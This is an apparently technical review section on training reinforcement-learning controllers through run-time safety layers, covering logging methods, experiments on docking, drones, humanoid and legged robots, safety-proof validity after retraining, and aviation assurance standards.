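A reinforcement learning algorithm improves a controller from a log of its experience. Each entry contains a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. Suppose the vehicle in the wall example is near its limit. The controller proposes accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, and the layer brakes at 4 instead. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe four ways to log this:

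- **Proposed action:** the entry says "accelerate at 3", followed by the reward and the next state that braking produced. This describes the vehicle and the layer as one system.
- **Proposed action with a penalty:** the entry is the same, but with a lower reward because the layer had to intervene.
- **Executed action:** the entry says "brake at 4". This describes the vehicle without the layer.
- **Both:** the log gets one entry for the penalised proposal and another for the executed action.

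The best choice depends partly on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn from actions that the current version of the controller chose. The layer's actions break this assumption, because the controller may have been very unlikely to pick them. Off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, can also learn from other programs' actions. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect proposed actions to suit on-policy learning and executed actions to suit off-policy learning.

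Logging only the proposal can cause the action aliasing described earlier. Proposals to accelerate at 1, 2 or 3 all lead to the same braking, so they all earn the same reward. Adding a penalty that grows with the correction makes their rewards differ. With a penalty of 0.01 times the squared correction, the three proposals lose 0.25, 0.36 and 0.49, and the algorithm can learn that the gentlest one is closest to being acceptable.

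In principle, this penalty does not lower the best performance the controller can reach. Any controller could be replaced by one that proposes the actions the layer would have executed. The machine would move exactly as before, and the new controller would incur no penalty as long as the layer leaves its own corrections unchanged. But learning algorithms explore by varying their actions at random, so a controller that works right at the edge of the envelope will often cross it by chance and incur the penalty. A heavy penalty can therefore teach the controller to stay further from the edge than safety requires.

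The type of correction also affects the controller's training data. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a projection layer produces disproportionately many actions at the edge of the permitted range, while a layer that switches to a backup produces many copies of the backup's command. In their tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions outright gave better results than projection, averaged over five learning algorithms. Adding a penalty improved performance further.

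### An experiment with 880 controllers

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared many of these choices in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 controllers, using 88 set-ups with ten random seeds each, and tested the finished controllers with and without a safety layer.

One of the three simulated tasks was to keep a pendulum upright, and the other two were to dock a spacecraft, in two and three dimensions. The spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from another craft and had to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The layer enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. Because that was still above the maximum docking speed, the layer could limit the speed of the approach but could not ensure a successful docking.

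The pendulum had one type of layer, but for docking Hamilton and colleagues tried four, each combining an explicit or implicit monitor with switching or projection. The table shows the percentage of two-dimensional docking attempts that succeeded for controllers trained with PPO. The controllers in the last column trained without a layer but received a penalty for breaking the speed limit.

| Layer | Trained through layer, no penalty: tested with layer | Same controllers, tested without | Trained through layer, penalty: tested with layer | Same controllers, tested without | Trained without layer: tested with layer |
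|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, switching | 85 | 83 | 88 | 89 | 67 |
| Explicit, projection | 96 | 23 | 93 | 80 | 68 |
| Implicit, switching | 92 | 34 | 73 | 46 | 91 |
| Implicit, projection | 96 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 78 |

Controllers trained through the implicit switching layer without a penalty succeeded in 92 per cent of trials with the layer on and 34 per cent with it off. This is an example of dependence, a loss of safe or successful behaviour when engineers remove the layer a controller trained with. With the layer on, runs averaged 483 steps, and the layer intervened on 137 of those steps. With it off, runs averaged 176 steps, and the controller broke the speed limit on 148 of those steps. The controllers had learned to fly too fast and rely on the layer to slow them down.

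Success rates alone can hide a controller's dependence on the safety layer. Controllers trained through the explicit switching layer without a penalty succeeded almost as often with the layer removed (83 per cent) as with it in place (85 per cent). But without the layer, they broke the speed limit on 155 of every 230 steps, while controllers trained with a penalty broke it on only about 1 step in 560.

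How much controllers depended on the layer also varied between tasks. On the pendulum, PPO controllers trained on their proposed actions scored about 988 out of 1,000 with or without the layer, probably because the reward already favoured staying upright, well away from the limit. In three-dimensional docking with the implicit switching layer, controllers trained without a penalty succeeded in 50 per cent of trials with the layer and 44 per cent without it. Controllers trained with a penalty succeeded in 89 per cent with the layer and 92 per cent without it.

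Logging the executed action worked very badly with PPO. In two-dimensional docking, PPO controllers trained this way succeeded in at most 2 per cent of trials, whichever layer they used. This fits the expectation that on-policy algorithms should learn from their own proposals. The experiment provides little evidence about off-policy learning in docking, because soft actor-critic rarely docked under any arrangement. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this partly to reward values chosen for PPO.

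Hamilton and colleagues ranked the training methods by how well the controllers performed *without* the layer. On that measure, training without a layer but with a penalty for violations was the most consistent method, followed by training through the layer with a penalty. Results with the layer on are more relevant to a builder who intends to keep it. Of these two methods, training through the layer then did better with three of the four layers, by 17 to 25 percentage points, and worse with the implicit switching layer, by 18 points. Its runs were also about a third shorter with the two projection layers.

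These comparisons between groups are noisy. The controllers in the last column never trained with a layer, so the type of layer should not have affected how they learned. Yet when Hamilton and colleagues tested them without one, the four groups succeeded in 68, 69, 93 and 76 per cent of trials. A gap of 20 points between two groups of ten controllers may therefore be due to chance. The falls from 96 per cent to 23 and 19 are much stronger evidence, because they come from testing the same controllers with and without the layer.

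### When dependence matters

If the safety layer is always present, relying on it does not by itself reduce a controller's capability. Under the theorem on perfect filters, a controller that relies fully on the layer can still match the best safe controller. A proof that covers every possible controller also covers one that relies on the layer.

However, that proof relies on assumptions about the sensors and the machine, and these must hold much more often when a controller depends on the layer. With the implicit switching layer, the controllers trained without a penalty needed 137 interventions per run, while those trained without a layer but with a penalty for speeding needed 0.6. If a stale sensor reading or an unmodelled load made 1 intervention in 100,000 fail, the dependent controllers would fail in about 1 run in 730, and the others in about 1 in 160,000.

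The controller's dependence on the layer also matters if the layer can switch itself off, as the F-16's collision-avoidance system does when its data are doubtful. A similar problem arises if engineers change the layer's settings or move the controller to a machine with a different layer, because the controller may have learned to rely on the old layer's corrections.

Frequent interventions also make the layer less useful as a warning. If a layer normally intervenes once a month, three interventions in a day suggest that something is wrong with the controller or the machine. If it intervenes 137 times in every run, operators may not notice a fault that adds a few more.

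### How much it costs to reduce dependence

Penalising corrections can make the controller depend less on the layer, but it may also make the controller too cautious. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured both effects on a small Crazyflie drone. In simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight. The position limits were 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow it exactly without breaking them.

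Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained controllers with PPO, either by the standard method, without a safety layer, or with the layer in place. The layer planned a safe path 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction to the controller's action that kept such a path available. When they trained with the layer, they passed every action through it, penalised the squared size of each correction, and started each run from a state in which the layer could find a safe path. They trained five controllers per setting and tested each from 100 starting points.

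The tracking score in the table has a maximum of 250. The last column measures how sharply the motor commands changed during flights with the layer, so a lower number means less chattering.

| Training | Score with layer | Score without layer | Change in commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No layer, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Through layer, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
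| Through layer, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Through layer, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Through layer, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

Controllers trained without a layer lost 12 to 22 points when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added one. Part of that loss comes from the position limits, which stopped the drone from leaving the permitted area to follow the figure. Training through the layer with a penalty weight of 1 gave the highest score with the layer on. That score was 7 per cent above standard training without a penalty but less than 2 per cent above the best standard method, a small difference given that scores typically varied by about 14 points.

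The weight had a much larger effect on how much the controller depended on the layer. At a weight of 1, removing the layer cut the score from 214.1 to 31.2. At 10, the score was 210.7 with or without the layer. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 therefore removed the dependence in average tracking performance, lowered the score with the layer by 3.4 points, and halved the changes in command. A weight of 100 lowered the score by another 8 points and made the flight only slightly smoother. Without the layer, even the heavily penalised controllers broke the safety limits.

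Standard training also needed 2.5 times as many steps to reach a score of 200 as training through the layer with all three changes. In simulation, each step with the layer took about five times as long because the layer had to plan a path, so training to that score would have taken roughly twice as much computing time. Fewer steps matter more on a real machine, where each step takes a fixed time and a crash is expensive. Training through the layer also cut the share of training steps that broke a limit from 83 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the layer could always find a solution.

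The researchers then flew controllers on a real drone, five times per setting. The best controller trained through the layer scored 316.1 out of 375, while standard training scored 263.5 without a penalty and 311.7 with one. On hardware, too, a well-chosen penalty without a layer in training achieved most of the gain in tracking. The controller trained through the layer also changed its commands more sharply than the penalised standard controller. The safety guarantee does not strictly hold for the real flights, because the layer assumed a model error of at most 0.05 and the researchers measured errors of up to 0.13.

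### When a layer helps learning

Whether a layer speeds up learning depends on how often the task leads the controller towards danger. Oh and colleagues suggest this is why filtering helped more in Circle than in Goal, the two Safety Gymnasium tasks described earlier. An unfiltered learner wastes much of its experience on crashes in Circle, while the shortest route in Goal often avoids the obstacles anyway.

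The corrections can also decline during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a learned planner chose how sharply a drifting car should turn. Early in training, the filter changed these choices heavily, and the car still strayed far enough from its path to end the run. Later, the planner made smoother choices that needed few corrections. The planner also converged faster and earned higher average rewards when trained with the filter than without it.

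In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) measured capability by the average wait between commands. Their controllers chose each command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits were better because they used less computing and communication. If the layer predicted an unsafe state, it substituted a conventional controller and the shortest wait. On three simulated machines, removing the layer and its penalty shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. Replacing the layer with an adjustable penalty shortened it by 21 to 52 per cent and allowed frequent violations. With a hard limit in place, the controllers could learn to use long waits without keeping a wide margin against failure.

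That advantage disappeared on a more complex quadrotor with 12 state variables. The average wait was 0.302 seconds with the layer and 0.310 without it, although the quadrotor tilted about twice as much without it. The formal result for the backup also did not hold for this quadrotor at the chosen control interval.

The two studies got different results with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, it benefited more from training through a layer than soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, did. It performed poorly on Haroon and colleagues' pendulum, where its best average wait was about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.40 for an off-policy method. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to the rare, very large penalties in their task, which off-policy methods can replay from memory many times. Builders should therefore try both kinds of algorithm on their own task.

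### Training the filter at the same time

The drone's layer stayed fixed while its controller learned. *FAITH* (2026) instead trains the filter and the controller together, which makes it possible to test how much the extra coupling adds. One network estimates Q(s, u), the worst harm the machine will ever suffer if it takes action u in state s and then acts as safely as possible. A positive value means a violation. A second network acts as the filter. It receives the controller's proposal a and learns to output an action u that minimises

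‖u − a‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, u) + δ)

The first term keeps the correction small. The second adds a penalty when predicted harm exceeds a safety margin δ, with a weight λ that grows during training. If no action looks safe, the same formula favours the one with the least predicted harm. The task controller learns with PPO from its own proposals and the ordinary task reward, with no penalty for corrections.

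The researchers tested the method on Car-Circle, a version of the Circle task. When they trained everything together, the average return was 19.2 and every test run was safe. When they trained the controller without the filter and added the filter only afterwards, the return fell to 9.0 and 98.4 per cent of runs were safe. They also trained a new controller through a frozen copy of the finished filter, and the return was 18.5.

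The difference between 19.2 and 18.5 is smaller than the variation between training runs, so there is no clear evidence that the filter had to keep changing with the controller. The drop to 9.0 is much larger, but the controller may not be the only cause. The filter learned from the states the controller visited, and the researchers suggest that a controller trained without the filter proposes more unsafe actions, which makes a good filter harder to learn. Each result also comes from only three training runs.

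The learned filter in *FAITH* has no formal guarantee, and its safety depends heavily on the training settings. On a simpler test problem, reducing the final λ to a quarter of its normal value cut the share of safe runs from 100 per cent to almost zero.

### Separating the envelope from the training

That simpler problem is a double integrator, a body that moves along a line and can accelerate in either direction at up to 1 unit. It must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward is highest 2 units from the centre, so the best safe controller has to get close to the limit quickly and stay there. The problem's simplicity makes it possible to calculate the best safe return (S in the earlier notation) and to build an exact filter.

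| Controller and filter | Return | Gap to best safe controller | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller | −219.4 | 0 | 100% |
| Trained through the exact filter | −219.4 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Controller and filter trained together | −220.6 | 1.3 | 100% |
| Trained through a fixed copy of the learned filter | −221.1 | 1.7 | 99.98% |
| Learned filter, controller trained without it | −230.5 | 11.1 | 97.5% |
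| Trained through a restrictive filter | −241.4 | 22.0 | 99.95% |

Training through the exact filter nearly eliminated the avoidable loss, as the theorem on perfect filters predicts. The controller's return was within 0.03, or about 0.01 per cent, of the best safe return.

The restrictive filter caps the body's speed at roughly half its remaining distance from the limit per second. At the centre, the cap is 0.5, although full braking could stop the body in time from about 1.4. The controller trained with this filter still had a gap of 22, about twice that of the controller trained without its filter. In this example, a poor envelope widened the gap more than skipping joint training did.

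Loosening the restrictive filter did not solve the problem. At a setting six times as permissive, the filter let the body move too fast to stop, and no run was safe. The return rose to −187.5, better than any safe controller can achieve, because the body spent time in the forbidden region, where the reward was higher.

### A humanoid that gives up its balance

*FAITH* also tests its filter on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 powered joints. The robot had to follow walking commands while keeping every part of its body out of an area representing the space around a person. It managed this in 80.4 per cent of runs without a filter and 99.95 per cent with the *FAITH* filter, which kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return. A simpler filter, which corrected only the robot's walking speed and direction, achieved the same return with 99.71 per cent of runs safe. It had about 12 unsafe runs in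 4,096, compared with 2 for the *FAITH* filter.

In a harder task, each run began with a push to the robot. *FAITH* kept 85.5 per cent of these runs safe, compared with 21.5 per cent without a filter, but the average return fell from 123 to 80. After a strong push, the robot often gave up its balance and fell away from the person. The safety rule covered only the protected area, so a fall did not count as a violation.

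Some of this loss is unavoidable if falling away is the only way to protect the person. But the simpler filter at its strictest setting kept 84.5 per cent of runs safe with an average return of 115. That is a large difference in return, while the difference in safety is small enough to be due to chance. Much of *FAITH*'s loss in the push task may therefore come from its filter or training rather than the safety requirement. The researchers also demonstrated the controller on a real humanoid but did not measure how often it was safe.

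### Robots that compete

A controller may perform well in ordinary tests but lose to an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. *Turning Safety into Competence* examines whether a filter creates such weaknesses. It proves that if both players in a zero-sum game have perfect filters and reach an equilibrium in the filtered game, neither can do better by switching to any other safe strategy.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a player could gain by switching to another safe strategy. A perfect filter would leave every action in that strategy unchanged, so the player could also have used it in the filtered game, and the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium there. The result covers only safe strategies, so the same protection may not hold against an opponent willing to risk a crash.

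The researchers tested the idea with two simulated four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tried to reach the other's end first, and lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail, then froze the filter and trained the competing controllers with it in place.

For comparison, they trained controllers with four methods that handle safety inside the learning algorithm. They tested each one both as trained and with the same filter added afterwards, which gave eight baselines. Each of the nine entries played 31,200 games.

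| Training method | Wins, no filter | Safe games, no filter | Wins, with filter | Safe games, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the run at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Adjustable penalty for violations | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |
| Trained through the filter | Not tested | Not tested | 76.5% | 90.0% |

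Because an unsafe move loses the game, the win rate partly measures safety, and the last two columns help to separate safety from skill. Two of the baselines with an added filter were about as safe as the controller trained through the filter, but they won only 45 and 54 per cent of their games, while that controller won 76.5 per cent. All three used the same filter, so the difference came from how they were trained. The researchers report that the baselines kept proposing unsafe actions in some situations and that the repeated corrections weakened their play.

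Adding the filter after training did more harm in a version of the game with one attacker and one defender. The strongest baseline's win rate fell from 68 to 46 per cent, while its share of safe games stayed at about 69 per cent. The controller trained through the filter won 77.5 per cent of its games, and 88 per cent of them were safe.

To estimate how easily an opponent could exploit each controller, the researchers found its worst matchup among the nine methods. Against the controller trained through the filter, the strongest opponent's wins exceeded its losses by 11 per cent of games. For the baselines, the margin was 54 to 75 per cent. An opponent trained to beat the new controller might do better, so 11 per cent is a minimum. Even with the filter, about one game in ten included a violation.

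In a hardware test against a person, the robot trained through the filter scored in seven of ten attacks and stopped the person in seven of ten defences. The best baseline scored in five attacks and stopped the person in six defences. The person reached higher average peak speeds against the robot trained through the filter, so that robot did not have an easier opponent. However, a difference of one or two trials could easily be chance.

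### How much joint design is needed

In most of these experiments, the controller had to adapt to the layer, but the layer could stay fixed while it did. The *FAITH* tests give the clearest measurement. Training through a fixed copy of the filter recovered most of the difference between training without the filter and training everything together: 93 per cent in Car-Circle and 95 per cent on the double integrator.

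Those figures may slightly overstate how well fixed layers work, because the copied filter had already learned alongside a similar controller. The double integrator's exact filter avoids this problem because it came from the equations of motion, and the four-legged robots' filter avoids it because the researchers trained it before the task controllers. In both cases, a controller could learn to perform well behind a layer designed without it.

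A fixed layer still has to suit the task, as the restrictive filter on the double integrator shows. Engineers should therefore choose the backup and safety margins for the task, verify the layer, and only then train the controller through it.

If performance is still poor, the training log helps engineers find the cause. Interventions that become rarer during training suggest that the controller is still adapting. If they persist in the same places, engineers can check whether the layer is blocking a safe action there. If it is, they should improve the envelope, verify the new version and train again. If the layer already permits the safe action, a different penalty or learning algorithm is more likely to help.

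## Keep the safety proof valid for the combined system

Training a controller through a finished layer leaves the layer's code and proof unchanged. Joint design can go further and change the thresholds, the backup controller or the data the monitor uses. Engineers then need to know which of these changes the proof still covers.

### Three things to prove

The proof for the combined system has three parts:

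1. The monitor rejects every proposal that would take the machine out of the envelope, early enough for the backup to act.
2. The backup keeps the machine safe from every state in which it can take control.
3. Switching between the controllers, in either direction, does not cause a failure of its own.

The vehicle approaching a wall shows how the first two parts work together. Suppose its brakes respond instantly and are guaranteed to slow it at 4 metres per second squared, and its control cycle is 0.1 seconds. Its envelope contains every state in which the wall is at least v²/8 metres away, where v is its speed in metres per second. At 8 metres per second, the vehicle therefore needs 8 metres.

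If the controller proposes to hold that speed from 10 metres away, the vehicle will be 9.2 metres away after one cycle, so the monitor accepts the proposal. From 8.5 metres, the same proposal would leave the vehicle 7.7 metres away and unable to stop in time, so the backup brakes instead. The vehicle then ends the cycle 7.72 metres from the wall at 7.6 metres per second, and it needs 7.22 metres to stop from that speed. In both cases, a vehicle that starts the cycle inside the envelope also ends it there. The same argument applies to every later cycle, so the vehicle never hits the wall.

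In a real system, the machine keeps moving while the monitor calculates and the backup starts up. The backup therefore takes over in a later state than the one the monitor checked, and the proof must cover that later state. The industry standard ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

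The third part covers failures that neither controller would cause alone. For example, if the motor takes a quarter of a second to wind down from full power, the vehicle slows less at first than the backup's proof assumes. F3269 requires designers to rule out harmful transients like this. The switch must also pass on commands from exactly one source at any time.

### Why the proof can survive retraining

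The argument about the wall never mentions how the controller chooses its proposals, so it still holds after engineers retrain or replace the network.

A small shortcut can remove this advantage. Suppose engineers notice that their controller never accelerates near the wall. To save computing time, they use a monitor that checks only the vehicle's state, and they assume the vehicle holds its speed during the layer's 0.2-second delay. This monitor allows about 8.2 metres per second at 10 metres from the wall, and the system works.

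Then they retrain the network, and it now sometimes accelerates at 3 metres per second squared in the same place. During the delay, the vehicle covers 1.7 metres and speeds up to about 8.8 metres per second. It then needs 9.6 metres to stop but has only 8.3, so it hits the wall at about 3.3 metres per second. The layer has not changed, but its proof depended on how the old controller behaved.

Engineers can avoid this by enforcing the assumption. If the layer blocks all acceleration near the wall, the proof again holds for any network. The block reduces capability somewhat because it also stops safe acceleration, but engineers can measure the loss and decide whether checking each proposal instead is worth the extra computing.

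Other proofs concern the network itself. Cofer (2023) describes a formal check of a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The check confirmed that the network always turns its aircraft away from any other within 2,750 metres that is flying in the same direction. It also found that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A check like this can find faults that a safety layer would otherwise have to correct in flight, but the result applies only to one trained version, so engineers have to repeat the check after retraining.

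### How joint design can weaken assurance

The main objection to joint design is that it can make the controller and the layer fail together. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous action once in 10,000 hours, and the layer misses 1 such proposal in 10,000. If these failures are independent, the pair fails about once in 100 million hours. But if 1 per cent of the dangerous proposals come from a fault that also disables the layer, the pair fails about once in a million hours.

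Sensors are the most obvious shared cause. In the taxiing aircraft that Cofer described in 2020, both the learned network and one of the monitors find the runway's centre line in camera images, so glare could mislead both. Two other monitors estimate the aircraft's position from GPS and inertial sensors, but the system resets the GPS position using the camera monitor's estimate and starts the inertial estimate from the better of the GPS and camera estimates. An error in the camera monitor could therefore spread to all three position estimates.

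Shared software and data can have the same effect. A bug in a shared library could corrupt both the controller's output and the monitor's check of it. If engineers use the same recordings to train the network and set the monitor's error limits, both the network and the limits may be wrong in a situation missing from those recordings.

A wrong assumption about the machine is the hardest shared cause to notice. Suppose the simulator and the layer's proof both assume braking of 5 metres per second squared, but the real brakes deliver 4.5. A controller trained through the layer may learn to hold 10 metres per second until the layer brakes 10 metres from the wall, because that is the fastest safe run in the simulator. The real vehicle would hit the wall at about 3.2 metres per second. A controller trained separately might have started braking at 12 metres and stopped in 11.1, and this early braking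 would have hidden the layer's error. Joint training removes that unplanned margin, and tests in the same simulator cannot detect the wrong braking figure.

### Joint design with a separate proof

Advocates of joint design can reply that the controller and the layer can be designed together while the proof and the running code stay separate. An optimiser may adjust both to find a good threshold or backup. Engineers then freeze the layer and prove it safe without using any result about the controller. Whether the proof holds does not depend on how the threshold was chosen.

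Engineers can also start with the proof, for example by proving that the layer is safe for every threshold between 14.5 and 20 metres, and then let the optimiser choose any value in that range. Zhao and colleagues' jointly trained filter is similar, because its network can set the limit freely only where the proof holds for any value.

The layer should also run separately from the network, with its own memory and guaranteed processor time, so that a crash or an endless loop in the network cannot stop it. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of preliminary recommendations to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by Brat and Pai (2023) of NASA's Ames Research Center, recommends a monitor as independent as possible of the system it supervises. Conditions that make that system fail must not also disable the monitor or the backup.

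ASTM deals with shared data by placing a verified input manager in front of the monitor and the backup. The input manager checks that each value is in range and consistent with other measurements. For example, it would reject a compass heading of 400 degrees. If the compass reads 90 degrees when the aircraft's heading is 120 degrees, the reading passes the range check, and the input manager can catch the error only by comparing the reading with an independent measurement or a model of how the aircraft moves.

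Separation protects well against shared software faults and reasonably well against shared sensors and data, provided that the builder pays for extra sensors and keeps some recordings out of training. It protects less against shared assumptions, because a separate proof can use the same wrong braking figure. Engineers need to measure braking on the real machine, and ideally a team that did not build the simulator should do it. Brat and Pai likewise require developers to verify that the operating conditions assumed for the monitor and backup match the real ones.

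Zheng and colleagues propose writing such assumptions into contracts between the components. A contract for a camera network might state the lighting, sensor quality and longest delay under which its output should be reliable. They want engineers to version these contracts and update them when the model, its training data or the conditions of use change. If the layer's proof cites such a contract, it is clear that retraining the network can affect the proof.

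### After retraining the controller

If engineers retrain the network without changing the safety layer, and the proof covers every command the network could propose, they do not have to verify the envelope or the backup again. They still have to check that the new network cannot slow the monitor down, for instance by using more of a shared processor, and that its commands have the same format and units as before.

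They should also check any error limit that came from data. If the position reading is 0.05 seconds old, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second has moved 0.5 metres since the reading, and one travelling at 15 has moved 0.75 metres. An error limit based on data from a controller that never exceeded 10 metres per second is too small for a faster controller, unless the safety layer itself caps the speed at 10.

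The number of interventions can also change, since it varied greatly between controllers in the spacecraft docking experiments. Each intervention relies on the layer's hardware and sensors, so engineers should measure the new controller's performance and, as part of the safety evidence, its intervention rate.

### After moving the threshold

Changing the distance at which the safety layer engages changes the layer itself. At 10 metres per second, with guaranteed braking of 4 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the layer has to engage 14.5 metres from the wall. Suppose an optimiser finds that engaging at 13.5 metres improves performance, and the vehicle stops safely in every test because the test track is dry. With only the guaranteed braking, the vehicle would hit the wall at about 2.8 metres per second, so this threshold fails the proof despite the test results.

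| Evidence | After retraining the controller | After moving the threshold closer to the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's decisions and timing | Still valid if the network cannot delay the monitor | Verify again |
| Backup's safety | Still valid | Verify from the new takeover states |
| Switching | Still valid if the proof allows any previous command | Verify in the new takeover states |
| Limits on sensor errors | Check for new speeds and conditions | Check at the shorter distance |
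| Intervention rate and performance | Measure again | Measure again |

Moving the threshold away from the wall usually takes less work because it gives the backup more room. Engineers still have to confirm that the backup's proof covers the earlier states in which it now takes over, and they should expect more unnecessary interventions. The rule for returning control can often change without a new proof, as in Damare and colleagues' electricity grid.

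This comparison mostly supports the reply to the objection. Joint design need not weaken the proof, but each change to the layer requires new verification, while a change to the controller mainly requires new measurements. A team that expects to retrain often therefore has another reason to finalize the layer first.

### Hazards that the proof leaves out

A safety proof covers only the hazards that engineers wrote into it. The humanoid robot in the *FAITH* tests could fall over without breaking its safety rule, so it might have fallen just as often with a better filter for the same rule.

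An action that removes one hazard can create another. Stopping is usually safe for a delivery robot in an empty yard, but it can cause a collision on a motorway. Suppose a car and a lorry 15 metres behind it are both travelling at 20 metres per second. The car's safety layer brakes for an obstacle, and the lorry driver takes 1 second to react. Even if both vehicles brake equally hard, the lorry hits the car, because it travels 20 metres before its driver brakes. A proof that covers only collisions with obstacles ahead would still hold in this case.

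Adding a second proof for traffic behind is not enough, because the car may be able to avoid the obstacle by braking hard, or the lorry by braking gently, but have no action that avoids both. Engineers must therefore compute the envelope for all the hazards together. It will often be smaller than the set of states that are safe from each hazard separately, so some of the lost capability comes from the safety requirement rather than from poor design.

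The same issue affects how engineers use F3269. Under the standard, they calculate the layer's coverage, meaning the states in which it can protect the aircraft:

coverage = (states where at least one monitor works) ∩ (states where at least one backup works)

The symbol ∩ means that a state must belong to both groups. Suppose a drone has a monitor for terrain and a backup that avoids other aircraft. If engineers calculate one group for each hazard, a state near a hillside may count as covered under the formula even though the drone has no proven escape from the hill. Each backup in the formula must handle the hazard the monitor detects without creating another.

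F3269 requires designers to use the layer only within its coverage. If there are several backups, designers must also prioritize them, for example by choosing the one with the lowest risk. On a runway, slowing down may rank above stopping, because a stationary aircraft can block the next one to land.

### What F3269 says about unnecessary interventions

ASTM wrote F3269 for unmanned aircraft, though it notes that parts may suit crewed aircraft and ground systems. The standard marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". The bounds, coverage, timing and safe switching are requirements. An acceptable false-alarm rate and protection against rapid switching back and forth are only recommendations.

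A layer that took over needlessly on every flight could therefore meet the mandatory safety requirements. ASTM recommends writing an acceptable false-alarm rate into the aircraft's specification but lets the designer choose it. An appendix on ground-collision avoidance explains that a threshold that is too cautious impedes the pilot's mission, while one that is not cautious enough may let system errors breach a safety limit.

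ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, shows that the 2017 text was more direct about capability. That text said manufacturers "should strive to minimize false or nuisance triggers" because these reduce users' confidence and operational efficiency. It also said that repeated recoveries in one mission could be a sign that the supervised function was not working properly. This warning is useful for learned controllers only if the layer rarely intervenes in normal use.

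F3269 also supports the idea of retraining behind a fixed layer. ASTM lists faster and cheaper development among the standard's benefits, because manufacturers can upgrade the unverified function after certification with few changes to the approval. In practice, this depends on the regulator.

### NASA's stricter view of the controller

Brat and Pai compared their recommendations with ASTM's F3269 and found that the two mostly agree. They differ on whether a run-time layer can replace assurance of the supervised function during development. ASTM presents the layer as a possible alternative, although it warns designers not to use it to make up for a poor function. Brat and Pai say that developers must still meet their usual assurance obligations for the function as a second line of defence, because the function and the layer may interact in ways that neither analysis predicted.

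For a builder, this makes a proof that covers any controller less useful in practice. The proof may still hold after retraining, but NASA's approach requires separate evidence for the retrained network. That evidence is also useful for capability, since a well-tested network should trigger fewer interventions by the safety layer.

Brat and Pai focus on safety and set aside layers meant to protect a system's functional performance, but one of their recommendations comes closer than F3269's requirements to addressing lost capability. They write that the monitor's performance criteria, including how often it triggers a recovery, "shall" fit both its safety role and the performance expected of the supervised system. They add that a more safety-critical monitor may justify more false alarms, and that designers should weigh the consequences of a failed response against the benefit of a successful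 one. They give no numerical limit for either, and no method for separating avoidable losses of capability from those that safety requires.

### Regulators in late 2026

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) approach as standards first and the FAA's as applications first.

The FAA settles new questions case by case, in documents called issue papers. One early case was a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. This network was level D, and a pilot decided whether to follow its advice. Even so, the FAA did not accept that being one component of a larger system was a reason to relax the usual assurance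 requirements.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles for developing assurance methods but, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, does not yet prescribe detailed certification rules. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on 28 September 2026.

Research for the FAA continues. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examined run-time layers among other methods and recommended new AI-specific standards and certification processes. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried a different approach on a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. Developers would argue that the system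 has three properties (intent, correctness and innocuity) instead of following a fixed process. The FAA sponsored this study, but it is not FAA policy.

EASA has published more general guidance, but much of it is still in draft. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) describes a move towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

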